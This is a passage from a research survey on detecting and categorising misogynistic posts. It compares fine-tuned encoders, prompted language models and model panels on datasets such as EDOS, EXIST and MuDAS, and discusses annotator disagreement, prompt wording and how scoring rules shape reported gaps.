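Sending uncertain posts to larger models raised Alajmi and Pergola's average F1 across subtypes by 17 points, but more than four-fifths of that gain came from two subtypes that together make up only 32 of the 970 test posts. F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.97 for backhanded compliments and from 0.10 to 0.93 for condescending explanations, but fell from 0.41 to 0.19 for supporting the mistreatment of individual women. A platform that cared most about detecting this last subtype would be better off with the fine-tuned model alone, despite its much lower average.

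Detection may also need less training data than categorisation. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,536 EXIST posts to label posts as sexist or not, which raised its macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.82. Training on a random half of those posts raised it to 0.81, and training on 554 posts on which annotators mostly agreed raised it to 0.80. A dataset of 554 posts would contain only a few examples of many of the categories in this field.

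Better systems have not closed the gap between detection and categorisation. The best EDOS score for detection was 14 points higher than the best score for the four categories in 2023, and 18 points higher in Alajmi and Pergola's results. The gap between detection and the eleven subtypes stayed at about 32 points, even when comparing the best score for each task.

Rare categories account for only some of the errors. Kirk and colleagues found that the leading 2023 systems often confused descriptive attacks with gender stereotypes, and aggressive attacks with casual slurs. These are the four largest subtypes, with 417 to 717 training posts each. Alajmi and Pergola's best system had an F1 of only 0.56 for aggressive attacks, which have 673 training posts. Like an annotator, a system has to infer the writer's intent to separate these attacks from casual slurs. More examples might help somewhat,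 but many of these posts don't contain enough information to tell which category they belong to.

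## Using prompted language models

A fine-tuned categoriser learns the difference between stereotyping and dominance from labelled posts, whereas researchers using a prompted language model describe the difference in the prompt. The model calculates which words are likely to follow the prompt, so adding a definition or rule changes how likely it is to answer "yes", "no" or "stereotyping".

A full prompt gives the model a role, a definition of misogyny, a list of categories, rules for posts that fit more than one category, worked examples and a format for the answer. Short prompts leave some of these out. This invented prompt for binary identification has a role, a definition and an answer format:

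> You moderate comments on a public forum. A comment is misogynistic if it attacks, demeans or stereotypes women because they are women. Swearing alone does not count, and neither does quoting abuse to criticise it. Is the comment below misogynistic? Answer only "yes" or "no".
>
> Comment: Women can't read maps, so leave the route to the men.

A prompt for behaviour categorisation needs the categories and some rules for choosing between them:

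> The comment below is misogynistic. Choose one category.
>
> Threat: the writer threatens or encourages harm to women. If a comment contains a threat, always choose this.
>
> Stereotyping: a fixed claim about what women are like or can do.
>
> Dominance: a claim that men should lead or control women, made without a stereotype.
>
> Discredit: an insult that fits none of the categories above.
>
> Example: "Women are too emotional to vote" is stereotyping.
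>
> Answer with the category name only.
>
> Comment: Women can't read maps, so leave the route to the men.

The map post counts as stereotyping because of the definition of dominance, which follows the Danish codebook. Without that definition, the prompt would not specify which category the researchers preferred.

### Which parts of a prompt matter

Wang and colleagues compared five prompts for binary identification on eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o (2024) to GPT-5.4 (2026). They tested each prompt on English and Spanish posts from EXIST, with and without examples.

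| Prompt | Average macro-F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of five criteria | 0.731 | 0.031 |
| Definition with five subcategories | 0.728 | 0.028 |
| Role of a trained EXIST annotator | 0.722 | 0.040 |
| Request to reason step by step | 0.675 | 0.041 |
| One-line instruction | 0.661 | 0.080 |

The one-line instruction had the lowest average and by far the most variable results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was only slightly better.

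Definitions probably help because datasets use words in unusual ways. EXIST counts a woman's report of harassment as a sexist post, and a model is unlikely to label it that way without being given the definition. Alajmi and Pergola built up their EXIST prompts in stages for six roles. In every role, adding the definition improved the score most, raising ICM, a similarity score used in EXIST, by 0.10 to 0.14. Giving the role a more detailed background changed ICM by −0.01 to +0.04.

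The wording of the definition still matters with newer models. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, GPT-5.6 Terra labelled Arabic comments using either a gender-neutral definition of sexism or the annotators' own, which covers only sexism against women. The annotators' definition reduced false alarms by about 13% and barely changed recall. Many of the extra false alarms under the neutral definition were criticisms of men. Adding 24 labelled examples to the prompt with the annotators' definition cut false alarms by another 12%.

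### Eleven kinds of abuse on GitHub

In *Beyond Binary Moderation*, Dev, Sultana and Bosu (2025) give the most detailed account of developing a prompt for categorisation. They studied comments on GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code. Their eleven categories of abuse are discredit, stereotyping, dominance, damning, sexual harassment, threats of violence, sexual objectification, victim blaming, maternal insults, comments on physical appearance, and anti-LGBTQ+ abuse. A twelfth label is for neutral comments.

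Several definitions do not mention women. Discredit covers any disrespectful criticism of someone's skill or intelligence, and the example of a threat is about smashing a laptop. The scores therefore cover more kinds of abuse than misogyny.

The test set had 1,000 neutral comments and 440 abusive ones, with about 40 in most categories of abuse. Most of the comments came from an earlier dataset, whose annotators initially reached a kappa of 0.66 on whether a comment was abusive and 0.42 on its category. Dev and colleagues added 146 comments that they found by searching GitHub for keywords, and these included 39 of the 40 examples of victim blaming.

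They tried six models on a smaller set of 320 comments, kept the best three, and tested successive versions of the prompt on the full set. Their main score was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels no better than chance. The table shows some of these prompt versions.

| Prompt version | Main change | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
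| 00 | Short definitions, no examples | 0.349 | 0.354 | 0.270 |
| 05 | Guidance on tone and sarcasm | 0.330 | 0.366 | 0.325 |
| 14–16 | "Victim blaming" renamed "deflection", with new rules | 0.402 | 0.335 | 0.254 |
| 17 | Clearer definitions of discredit and sexual harassment | 0.490 | 0.363 | 0.312 |
| 18 | Fewer examples (18) | 0.485 | 0.398 | 0.383 |
| 19 | 33 examples, fuller rules for sarcasm and overlaps | 0.501 | 0.451 | 0.362 |

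GPT-4o improved most when Dev and colleagues shortened two definitions and made them describe behaviour more clearly. The same change helped Llama much less. Prompt versions 14–16 helped GPT-4o but left the other two models below their starting scores, so a prompt tuned on one model may not suit another.

With the first prompt, no model identified any victim blaming. Dev and colleagues renamed the category "deflection" and later "dismissing", and GPT-4o's F1 for it eventually reached 0.86. They credit the clearer name, but they also added rules and examples. The comments found by keyword search may also resemble one another, which would make a few examples unusually helpful.

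With the final prompt, GPT-4o flagged 337 of the 440 abusive comments and only six of the 1,000 neutral ones, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 77%. Its overall accuracy of 84.1% implies that it chose the right category for about 217 abusive comments, or only about half of them.

GPT-4o labelled 21 of the 40 discredit comments neutral and confused 15 cases of sexual harassment with anti-LGBTQ+ abuse, often because of a word such as "gay". In one comment that the dataset labels dominance, the writer tells someone to stop being emotional and adds, "This is why women don't belong in tech". GPT-4o chose discredit, but stereotyping would also be reasonable.

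Some of the dataset's labels are questionable too. For example, "Sort Clean Up, Halfling Female, Heads" is labelled as discredit, although it looks like a note about artwork for a fantasy game. Annotators and models would both need the surrounding discussion to classify it reliably.

Dev and colleagues revised the prompt after studying errors on the same comments they used for the final score, so 0.501 is probably too high for new comments. On the other hand, GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is several generations old. The study is better evidence of how much prompt wording matters than of how well current models can categorise abuse.

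### Sending uncertain posts to a panel

Alajmi and Pergola (December 2025) combined fine-tuned and prompted models. Their small fine-tuned model labels the posts it classifies with high confidence and sends the others to a panel of prompted models.

For binary identification, a post goes to the panel if the probability of the more likely answer is below a threshold. For categories, a post goes to the panel only if the top probability is below one threshold and its lead over the second is below another. If these thresholds were 0.60 and 0.15, a post with probabilities of 0.46 for animosity and 0.40 for derogation would go to the panel. A post with 0.50 for derogation and 0.20 for the next category would not, because the lead is 0.30. Alajmi and Pergola chose their thresholds using development data.

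In the best version, Llama 3.3 70B first labels the post in six separate roles: an ordinary person, a linguist, a psychologist, a legal expert, a gender studies expert and a victim of sexism. Each answer includes a reason and a confidence score. The model then writes a debate between the six roles and summarises it. Another model, Cogito 70B, chooses the final label.

The panel improved all three EDOS scores, with the largest gain on the eleven subtypes. On EXIST 2025, where Alajmi and Pergola tested only detection, it raised macro-F1 from 0.826 to 0.839. This gain was smaller than the one from their changes to the fine-tuned model's training, which had already raised the score from 0.793 to 0.826.

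The choice of model for the panel affected the two largest categories in opposite ways:

| F1 on EDOS | Threats | Derogation | Animosity | Prejudiced discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| With Llama 3.3 70B panel | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| With Qwen 2.5 72B panel | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

Both panels were much better at threats and prejudiced discussion, but each improved on either derogation or animosity and got worse on the other. EDOS separates these two categories mainly by tone, and the models seem to place the boundary at different points.

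It is unclear how much the debate itself contributed, because the panel's prompts included definitions and examples while the single-model comparisons used one-line prompts without definitions. Llama 3.3 70B had an ICM of 0.30 on EXIST with a one-line prompt and between 0.57 and 0.60 with the full prompt for a single role, though perhaps not on the same posts. The debate then raised the roles' scores by up to 13%. A single call with a good prompt might therefore provide much of the benefit.

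It would also be much cheaper. Each post sent to the panel requires nine calls to a large model: six for the roles and one each for the debate, summary and judgement. Alajmi and Pergola don't report how many posts went to the panel or what it cost. If more than one post in nine goes to the panel, the system makes more large-model calls than it would by sending every post to a large model once.

A simpler way to use a classifier's confidence is to pass on only the cases it is unsure about. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a 2024 study of customer service messages in which those cases went to a large model. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the large model's, with half the delay. The uncertain cases can also go to people. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly classified 82% of EXIST posts overall and 95% of the half it was most confident about, so moderators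 could concentrate on the other half.

### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

General evidence on the accuracy of prompted models is mixed. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) concludes that large models can match fine-tuned specialist models when the prompt includes a few examples. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (2026) cites an evaluation on 16 datasets in which fine-tuned encoders beat prompted models on most tasks. The amount of labelled data may explain some of the disagreement. According to research cited in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, fine-tuned models need about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but on yes-or-no tasks they can need thousands to beat a prompt without examples.

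On EDOS, GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 0.73 for detection, 0.45 for the four categories and 0.34 for the subtypes, 8 to 17 points below Alajmi and Pergola's much smaller fine-tuned model. But their prompts for GPT-5.2 named the categories without defining them, so they didn't explain how EDOS separates animosity from derogation. When given a definition and examples in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra (2026) detected sexism in Arabic about as well as fine-tuned encoders.

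A newer model does not always score higher on an existing dataset. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's best macro-F1 in either language was 0.80, while GPT-5.4's was 0.75. These scores measure agreement with the majority of EXIST's annotators, so a model can score lower because it applies a different threshold for what counts as sexist, even if it interprets the posts just as well.

Prompted models may have an advantage when two posts use the same words for different purposes. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, wrote pairs of sentences in mixed Hindi and English. In one sentence, someone uses a slur against a woman, and in the other, the writer says doing so is wrong. The best of five simple trained classifiers got at least one sentence wrong in about a fifth of these pairs. A large language model labelled every sentence correctly, but it had helped write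 the test, so its perfect score is at best an upper limit.

A prompted model can use a definition and a few examples to identify a rare category, while an encoder may have too few posts to learn from. But the panel did worse than the fine-tuned model on one rare EDOS subtype, support for mistreating individual women. EDOS separates victim blaming from neutral statements about risk, and Alajmi and Pergola suggest that the fine-tuned model had learned how the annotators made this distinction, while the panel applied different standards.

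Prompted models are also worse at sorting posts by type of behaviour than at detecting misogyny. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 matched the final labels in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* more closely after misogyny and stereotyping were merged into one category. *Beyond Binary Classification* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with sorting videos into categories.

Encoders are much cheaper to run than prompted language models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two on general tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The table shows results for short review texts at January 2026 prices.

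| Model | Macro-F1 | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.94 | $8 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.87 | $192 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.90 | $387 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 0.92 | $327 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with examples | 0.94 | $600 |

The BERT figure leaves out the cost of labelling and training. Moderation prompts would also often be longer than these. At the same GPT-4o price of $2.50 per million tokens (pieces of words), a 2,000-token prompt with detailed rules would cost about $5,000 per million posts.

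Repeating the same prompt can give stable results. Over three runs on the reviews, the prompted models' macro-F1 varied less than that of encoders trained three times. However, a trained encoder normally gives the same answer every time, and its owner can keep that exact version. Valdes Gonzalez points out that a provider's update to a hosted model can change its answers even if the prompt stays the same. Keeping a copy of an open model such as Llama avoids this.

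When a platform changes its policy, moderators can rewrite the definition in a prompt in minutes, whereas an encoder usually needs newly labelled posts and more training. But the effect of a rewrite is hard to predict. The annotators' definition cut GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms by about a quarter on Moroccan comments but not at all on Saudi ones. Each new version of a prompt, like each new version of a model, therefore needs testing on labelled posts.

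### Whether a written reason explains the label

Dev and colleagues asked each model to give a short reason for its label. GPT-4o labelled a joke about someone's fat mother neutral and explained that it "expresses concern about health without mocking or insulting". This explanation is based on a literal reading of the joke, which helps a moderator see that the label is wrong, but it doesn't prove that the literal reading caused the error.

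The reasons a model gives for its labels can also repeat the prompt. After Dev and colleagues added a rule about gendered stereotypes and an example similar to a comment about "Karen", GPT-4o correctly labelled the comment as stereotyping, explaining that the name was used as a "gendered trope". The model may have applied the rule, or it may have matched the comment to the example and then used the rule's wording to justify the label.

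Language models write one piece of text at a time, so the order of the parts in an answer matters. Alajmi and Pergola's format puts the label before the justification. Unless the model reasons before it starts its answer, the justification comes too late to affect the label.

*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) detects implicit misogyny by prompting a model to state the assumption behind a text before giving a yes-or-no answer, rather than after. For "Women shouldn't talk about football", the assumption is that women cannot understand football. Because the assumption is written first, it can influence the answer, though the model may still rely on something else, such as the word "women".

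Researchers could test this by replacing the assumption and checking whether the label changes. Neither Dev and colleagues nor Alajmi and Pergola report such a test. Until such tests exist, moderators should check a model's reason against the post and the policy, especially before giving it to a user as grounds for removing a post.

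## Training and testing on annotators' disagreement

If two of three annotators say the map post is sexist and one says it isn't, most datasets record it as sexist and drop the third vote. A system trained on those labels gets no information about the disagreement. If it gives the third annotator's answer in a test, that counts as a mistake. Some researchers therefore keep every vote and use them all for training, scoring or both.

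### Three ways to train on the same votes

Call the share of annotators who say a post is sexist s, which is 2/3 here, and the probability that a system gives to "sexist" ŝ. Researchers can train the system towards one of three targets:

- The majority label: the target is 1, the same as for a post that all three annotators called sexist. The loss is −log ŝ.
- The vote share: the target is 2/3. The loss, called soft cross-entropy, is −[s log ŝ + (1 − s) log(1 − ŝ)].
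- One prediction per annotator: the encoder has a separate output for each annotator, with targets of 1, 1 and 0, and each output has its own ordinary loss.

To test how well a system matches the votes, researchers can use the distance 2|s − ŝ|. It adds the error in the share of "yes" votes to the equal error in the share of "no" votes, so it runs from 0 to 2. The table shows both losses and the distance for the post with a vote share of 2/3.

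| Probability of "sexist" (ŝ) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the vote share | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.54 | 0.65 |

When two-thirds of annotators label a post misogynistic, a system trained on the vote share has the lowest loss if it predicts a probability of 2/3. This discourages certainty about posts that divided the annotators, whereas with the majority label the loss keeps falling as the system becomes more certain of that label.

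Separate outputs for each annotator also show who disagreed. If three outputs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the predictions are yes, yes and no, which matches the vote share and identifies the dissenter. This only works if each annotator has labelled enough posts for the model to learn from.

### The MuDAS dataset

*What Majority Labels Hide* compares all three methods on MuDAS, a dataset released in November 2026. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers took the comments from 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and dress, and used a small language model to find and include more that were likely to be sexist.

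For each dialect, three native speakers, two men and one woman, labelled all the comments. Each had to be a citizen of the dialect's country, born and living there. An early pilot required only residence, and some of its participants gave markedly different labels from the rest. The stricter rule makes each group more representative of people raised in the country, but it removes some disagreement before the study begins.

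Even so, the annotators split on 34% of the comments. Much of this disagreement seems to reflect lasting differences in what each annotator counts as sexist, more than carelessness. The annotators were right on 95% to 100% of test comments with clear answers, and when 96 comments came up again later, they repeated their own label 93% of the time on average. But the published vote counts imply that two annotators from the same group agreed on only about 77% of comments. In the Moroccan group, one annotator called 33% of comments sexist and another 55%.

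### Similar scores, opposite errors

On the combined test set of 1,347 comments, GPT-5.6 Terra had a macro-F1 of 0.799. AraBERT, the better of two fine-tuned encoders trained on majority labels, had 0.771. The gap is small enough that it depends partly on how the researchers combined repeated runs. The errors behind the scores were very different, as these ranges across the test sets show:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Encoders |
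|---|---|---|
| Comments called sexist, relative to the majority labels | 1.14–1.49 times as many | 0.91–1.10 times as many |
| False alarms as a share of all errors | 71–86% | 42–58% |
| Missed comments among those that all three annotators called sexist | 3–11% | 12–26% |

Both kinds of system were wrong on 30–45% of contested comments, compared with 9–23% of unanimous ones. GPT-5.6 Terra was wrong most often on comments that only one annotator had called sexist, flagging more than half of them. The encoders were wrong most often on comments that two annotators had called sexist.

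One researcher sorted 245 of the errors by type. Of the 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra made, 35 were religious advice or rules about modesty, such as a comment telling a "sister" that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had labelled 23 of those 35 not sexist. Another 22 of the 89 were neutral debates about gender roles, money or law. The annotators labelled some comments about modesty sexist when the comments policed women's behaviour, so the model had to make a fine distinction. The data can't show whether the model is biased against religious content or interprets gender norms differently from these annotators.

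The encoders missed 73 sexist comments that GPT-5.6 Terra caught. Of these, 21 were longer comments in which a sexist generalisation was only a small part. Another 20 prescribed roles for women or praised them patronisingly. One, for example, listed a wife's duties as obedience and raising children. These comments contain few of the insults that an encoder easily learns to recognise.

The two systems have similar macro-F1 scores, but a platform's users would notice a large difference between them, because one would wrongly flag more religious discussion and the other would leave up more subtle sexism.

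Whether an answer counts as an error can also depend on which annotators formed the majority. GPT-5.6 Terra matched the two stricter Moroccan annotators on 83–85% of comments and the most lenient one on 73%. If the group had included two lenient annotators, the model would probably have scored lower with the same answers.

### What training on votes changed

Training on votes made almost no difference to how often AraBERT matched the majority. It brought the predictions slightly closer to the vote shares:

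| Combined test set | Macro-F1 | Average distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| AraBERT, majority label | 0.771 | 0.476 |
| AraBERT, vote share | 0.776 | 0.453 |
| AraBERT, one output per annotator | 0.777 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked for yes or no | 0.799 | 0.467 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked how many of three annotators would say yes | 0.809 | 0.398 |

Training on vote shares improved AraBERT only slightly overall because its distance fell by about 0.21 on contested comments but rose by about 0.08 on unanimous ones, which are more than twice as common. The training seems to have made the system's predictions less certain for all comments, including those the annotators agreed on.

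*ArMIS* (Almanea and Poesio, 2022) had found a similar pattern on 964 Arabic tweets in mixed dialects. Training on vote shares gave an accuracy of 77.8%, compared with 76.9% for majority labels and 78.0% for three separate classifiers, one per annotator. With only 145 test tweets, those differences amount to one or two tweets. But soft cross-entropy, which measures how well the model's probabilities fit the annotators' votes, improved from 0.91 with majority labels to 0.59 with vote shares.

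A platform could send contested comments to moderators if a system could identify them, but none of the systems tested on MuDAS did this reliably. Marking every comment as contested would give an F1 of 0.47 for finding contested comments on the combined test set. Only three of 16 encoder results beat the equivalent figure for their test set, and all three came from systems that marked too many comments as contested. One marked 56% of the Egyptian comments, when the true figure was 25%.

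The researchers also checked whether systems were less certain about contested comments. When one comment in a pair was contested and the other had been labelled unanimously, the best encoder was less certain about the contested one 67% of the time. A simple word-counting system reached 59% on the same comments, and guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.6 Terra did no better than word counts on most of the test sets. A model's confidence can still help find posts it is likely to get wrong, but it is a poor guide to which posts people disagree about.

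Part of the problem may be that three votes are too few to show which comments are contested. If two-thirds of a community would call a comment sexist, three members chosen at random would all agree a third of the time. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, cite research suggesting that about 12 annotators per post are enough to capture the level of disagreement.

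### Beliefs and attitudes behind the votes

Almanea and Poesio chose three annotators, who described their Islamic beliefs as liberal, moderate and conservative. The liberal woman labelled 311 of the 964 tweets misogynistic, the moderate woman 448 and the conservative man 424. Agreement, measured by kappa, was lowest between the liberal and the conservative, at 0.44, compared with 0.55 and 0.57 for the other pairs.

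Only one annotator represented each set of beliefs, so those differences could have been individual. Almanea and Poesio therefore asked 32 people to label 11 especially controversial tweets. Liberals called them misogynistic 80% of the time, moderates 72% and conservatives 39%. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women with the same beliefs, and concluded that beliefs matter more than gender.

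However, this reversed the direction of the difference in the first study, where the liberal annotator had used the label least. The second study also had only three conservatives, all men. Beliefs probably affect these judgements, but ArMIS doesn't show that either liberals or conservatives are generally stricter.

Jiang and colleagues measured annotators' attitudes more directly, using psychological questionnaires. They had 43 crowd workers complete these and relabel 1,600 posts from EDOS and from Guest and colleagues' dataset, with up to 23 labels per post. People who scored high on hostile neosexism, which includes opposition to women's demands for equality, had about 80% lower odds of calling a post sexist than people with moderate scores. The result was similar for people who strongly favoured social hierarchies. People who scored high on authoritarianism were more likely to call posts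 sexist, although the effect was not significant at the very highest scores.

Agreement among these workers was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.02, so some of the variation is likely to reflect carelessness or confusion rather than a point of view. Still, the labels were partly predictable. When Jiang and colleagues trained language models to predict each person's labels, the models did 31% better than a baseline that always gave the most common label. Adding a short description of the annotator's background and attitudes to the prompt could also improve the predictions.

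### Rankings in EXIST 2023

EXIST began scoring systems on annotators' vote shares in 2023. Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of EXIST 2023*, describe 10,034 tweets, each labelled by six crowd workers. Teams could submit yes-or-no answers, probabilities or both. The organisers used versions of ICM to compare the yes-or-no answers with majority labels and the probabilities with vote shares.

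The majority scoring left out tweets without a majority. The published totals imply that this removed 269 of the 2,076 test tweets, or 13%, all of them split three to three. A system's majority score therefore didn't reflect its performance on the most evenly divided tweets.

A team called Mario took the top three places on majority labels but came 14th, 15th and 16th on vote shares. A system from a team called SINAI won on vote shares but came 11th on majority labels. This could mean that the best systems for predicting the majority label are bad at representing annotators who disagree with it.

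A third comparison by Plaza and colleagues makes that less likely. When they scored the yes-or-no answers against the vote shares, Mario's entries kept the first three places, so the problem was their probabilities, which were probably too extreme. Their soft cross-entropy was about 1.9, compared with 0.8 for SINAI's winning entry. If four of six annotators call a tweet sexist, a system that gives "sexist" a probability of 0.99 makes the right decision but gets a heavy penalty. Developers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the whole system.

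Many teams still ignore annotators' votes. *Overview of EXIST 2024* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2024) reports 174 entries that gave probabilities and 238 that gave single answers. According to CLEF's *EXIST* page for 2026, the competition now adds heart rate, brain activity and eye-tracking data from people viewing the material.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

Almanea and Poesio argue that a single "correct" label is artificial for misogyny, and that systems should be able to reflect different points of view. Jiang and colleagues add that women who have experienced this kind of abuse may recognise subtle forms that others miss. If these women are a minority among the annotators, a majority vote discards their judgements in those cases.

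Removing contested posts from a dataset has a similar effect. An earlier dataset of Algerian Arabic comments kept only those on which all three annotators agreed. Passos and colleagues rejected that approach for their Brazilian posts because it would favour explicit misogyny. They used majority labels but recorded which were unanimous, so that others can test systems on the contested posts separately.

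The case for a single label is much the same as that for labelling under one written policy. A moderator must either remove the map post or leave it up, and disagreement may only show that the policy is unclear. Khan and colleagues argue that inconsistent labels give a system conflicting signals in training, and this is partly why they based their generated examples on definitions. Dutta and colleagues describe a project that dealt with disagreements through rounds of discussion and training on gender issues. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests that detailed guidelines can settle many disputes, at least about yes-or-no labels.

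Vote shares treat all dissenting annotators alike, even though their reasons for disagreeing matter. A Moroccan woman who sees a threat that two men miss adds information. An annotator who sees no sexism because they resent women's demands for equality also gives a real opinion, but few platforms would want their rule for flagging posts to depend on how many such people they hired.

One possible answer is jury learning, which *What Majority Labels Hide* describes. Developers model each annotator separately, then base the decision on a panel they have explicitly chosen. A platform would still have one rule, but it would have to say whose judgement the rule relies on. This would require good predictions of individual annotators' judgements, which the MuDAS results suggest current systems cannot yet make.

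Keeping the individual votes in a dataset is easier to justify than any particular way of training on them, because researchers who have only a majority label can't recover the votes it was calculated from.

### Split votes over categories

MuDAS can't show whether any of this helps sort comments by type of behaviour. Its guidelines describe eight types of sexism, but annotators recorded only whether a comment was sexist.

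EXIST does have votes on categories, and each annotator can choose several. Suppose all six annotators call the map post sexist, five choose "stereotyping and dominance", two choose "ideological and inequality" and one chooses "misogyny and non-sexual violence". The vote shares are 0.83, 0.33 and 0.17, which add up to more than 1. For the single-answer scoring, Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues count a category as correct if more than one annotator chose it (*Overview of EXIST 2025*, 2025). The map post would get the first two categories, even though four of the six annotators didn't choose the second.

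The 2023 rankings for categories also changed depending on whether systems were scored against the annotators' vote shares or their majority labels. Magnossão de Paula, Rizzi and colleagues (2023) trained directly on the conflicting labels. Their entries took the first three places on vote shares but came 11th, 13th and 17th on majority labels. On a scale where the annotators' actual vote shares score 1, their best entry scored 0.79, while a perfect set of majority labels would have scored 0.68. For yes-or-no detection, perfect majority labels scored 0.69, higher than the best system's 0.64.

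For categories, unlike detection, the ranking also changed when the organisers scored the systems' single answers against the vote shares. The winner on majority labels fell to 11th of 30. But a program that always answered "not sexist" beat every entry on this measure, and an entry with an average F1 of 0.002 came second among the teams. The ranking therefore reflects the scoring method more than how well each system predicted the annotators' votes.

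EDOS shows more clearly how often annotators disagree about categories. Khan and colleagues looked at the three original votes on each of the 970 sexist test posts. The table shows the six largest subtypes, with posts grouped by their final label.

| Final subtype | Posts | All three annotators agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive attacks | 205 | 18% | 54% | 28% |
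| Aggressive and emotive attacks | 192 | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Casual slurs | 182 | 33% | 48% | 19% |
| Gender differences and stereotypes | 119 | 8% | 35% | 57% |
| Incitement of harm | 73 | 19% | 44% | 37% |
| Support for systemic discrimination | 73 | 12% | 41% | 47% |
| All eleven subtypes | 970 | 18% | 47% | 35% |

All three annotators chose the same subtype for fewer than one post in five. Even for threats of harm, which might seem the easiest to recognise, all three agreed on none of the 16 posts. Some annotators may have thought a post wasn't sexist at all, so the figures could overstate disagreement about the subtypes.

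About a third of the posts had no majority subtype, and an expert chose the "correct" label. Khan and colleagues trained their systems on the final labels, so their results don't show whether training on vote shares would have worked better. With only three votes per post and eleven subtypes, the shares would also be very rough. A post with votes for three different subtypes would have a target of 1/3 for each of those subtypes, whether the annotators had found three reasonable readings or two of them had made mistakes.

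## Scoring the two tasks

Detectors have scored higher than categorisers in all the competitions described so far, but the size of the gap depends partly on how the organisers calculated the scores. Four competitions used four sets of rules:

| Competition | Detection score | Posts the categoriser received | Category score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 | Accuracy | All posts | Average F1 for five categories, then averaged with the score for targets |
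| ArMI 2021 | Accuracy | All posts | Average F1 for seven categories and "none" |
| EDOS 2023 | Macro-F1 | Sexist posts only | Average F1 for four categories |
| EXIST 2025 | ICM | All posts | ICM |

ICM, the Information Contrast Measure, is a similarity score explained below. The other three rules can give very different results for the same system. Suppose a system with two categories labels 1,000 posts, with these invented results:

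| Correct label | System said "none" | System said discredit | System said stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (600 posts) | 540 | 45 | 15 |
| Discredit (300 posts) | 45 | 240 | 15 |
| Stereotyping (100 posts) | 35 | 25 | 40 |

This system detects misogyny with a macro-F1 of 0.85. When sorting posts by type, it has an F1 of 0.89 for "none", 0.79 for discredit and 0.47 for stereotyping. The ArMI rule averages all three, which gives 0.71. The AMI rule leaves out "none", which gives 0.63 before the target score is included. Missed posts and false alarms still lower the AMI figure, because they reduce recall and precision for the two remaining categories.

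Under the EDOS rule, the system receives only the 400 misogynistic posts and has to choose a category for each, including the 80 it had called "none". If it gets 60 of those 80 right (40 discredit and 20 stereotyping), its score rises to 0.78. The gap between detection and categorisation is then 7 points under the EDOS rule, 14 under the ArMI rule and 22 under the AMI rule.

When "none" is one of the possible answers, many category errors are detection errors. *Sexism Identification in Tweets and Gabs using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a categoriser that assigned a sexist category to 287 non-sexist texts (13% of the test set) and labelled 250 sexist texts (11.3%) as non-sexist. For nearly a quarter of all texts, it misjudged whether the text was sexist at all.

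### The AMI and ArMI results

The table shows the best scores that Fersini, Nozza and Rosso report for AMI at Evalita and that Mulki and Ghanem report for ArMI. The AMI baseline was a simple classifier that used counts of 1,000 words, and ArMI had no equivalent baseline.

| | Accuracy from always giving the more common answer | Detection accuracy, baseline | Detection accuracy, best | Second task, baseline | Second task, best |
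|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI, English | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.704 | 0.370 | 0.406 |
| AMI, Italian | 0.512 | 0.830 | 0.844 | 0.487 | 0.493 |
| ArMI, Arabic | 0.61 | – | 0.919 | – | 0.665 |

The text of the AMI overview gives the Italian winner's score on the second task as 0.501, but its results table gives 0.493. The 0.501 is the score of a team that corrected its file format after the deadline.

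Most AMI entries did worse than the baseline on the second task. Only two English entries, both from the same team, and one official Italian entry beat it. These systems are far out of date, but their results show that a score of 0.49 means little without knowing what a very simple program would get.

Mulki and Ghanem compared their results with those from the AMI competitions. They found that detection scores were broadly similar, but that the best category score was about 0.67 in Arabic and only 0.4 to 0.5 in English, Spanish and Italian. This gap may not mean that Arabic is easier to categorise, because the AMI figure includes targets and leaves out "none", while the ArMI figure includes "none" and leaves out targets.

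The winning ArMI team's results for each class show how much "none" matters. Their paper, *Deep Multi-Task Models for Misogyny Identification and Categorization on Arabic Social Media* (El Mahdaouy, El Mekki and colleagues, 2022), reports F1 for each class on 787 tweets held back from training. The table gives the scores for one of their models, trained with ordinary loss and with focal loss.

| Class | Tweets | F1, ordinary loss | F1, focal loss |
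|---|---|---|---|
| None | 306 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
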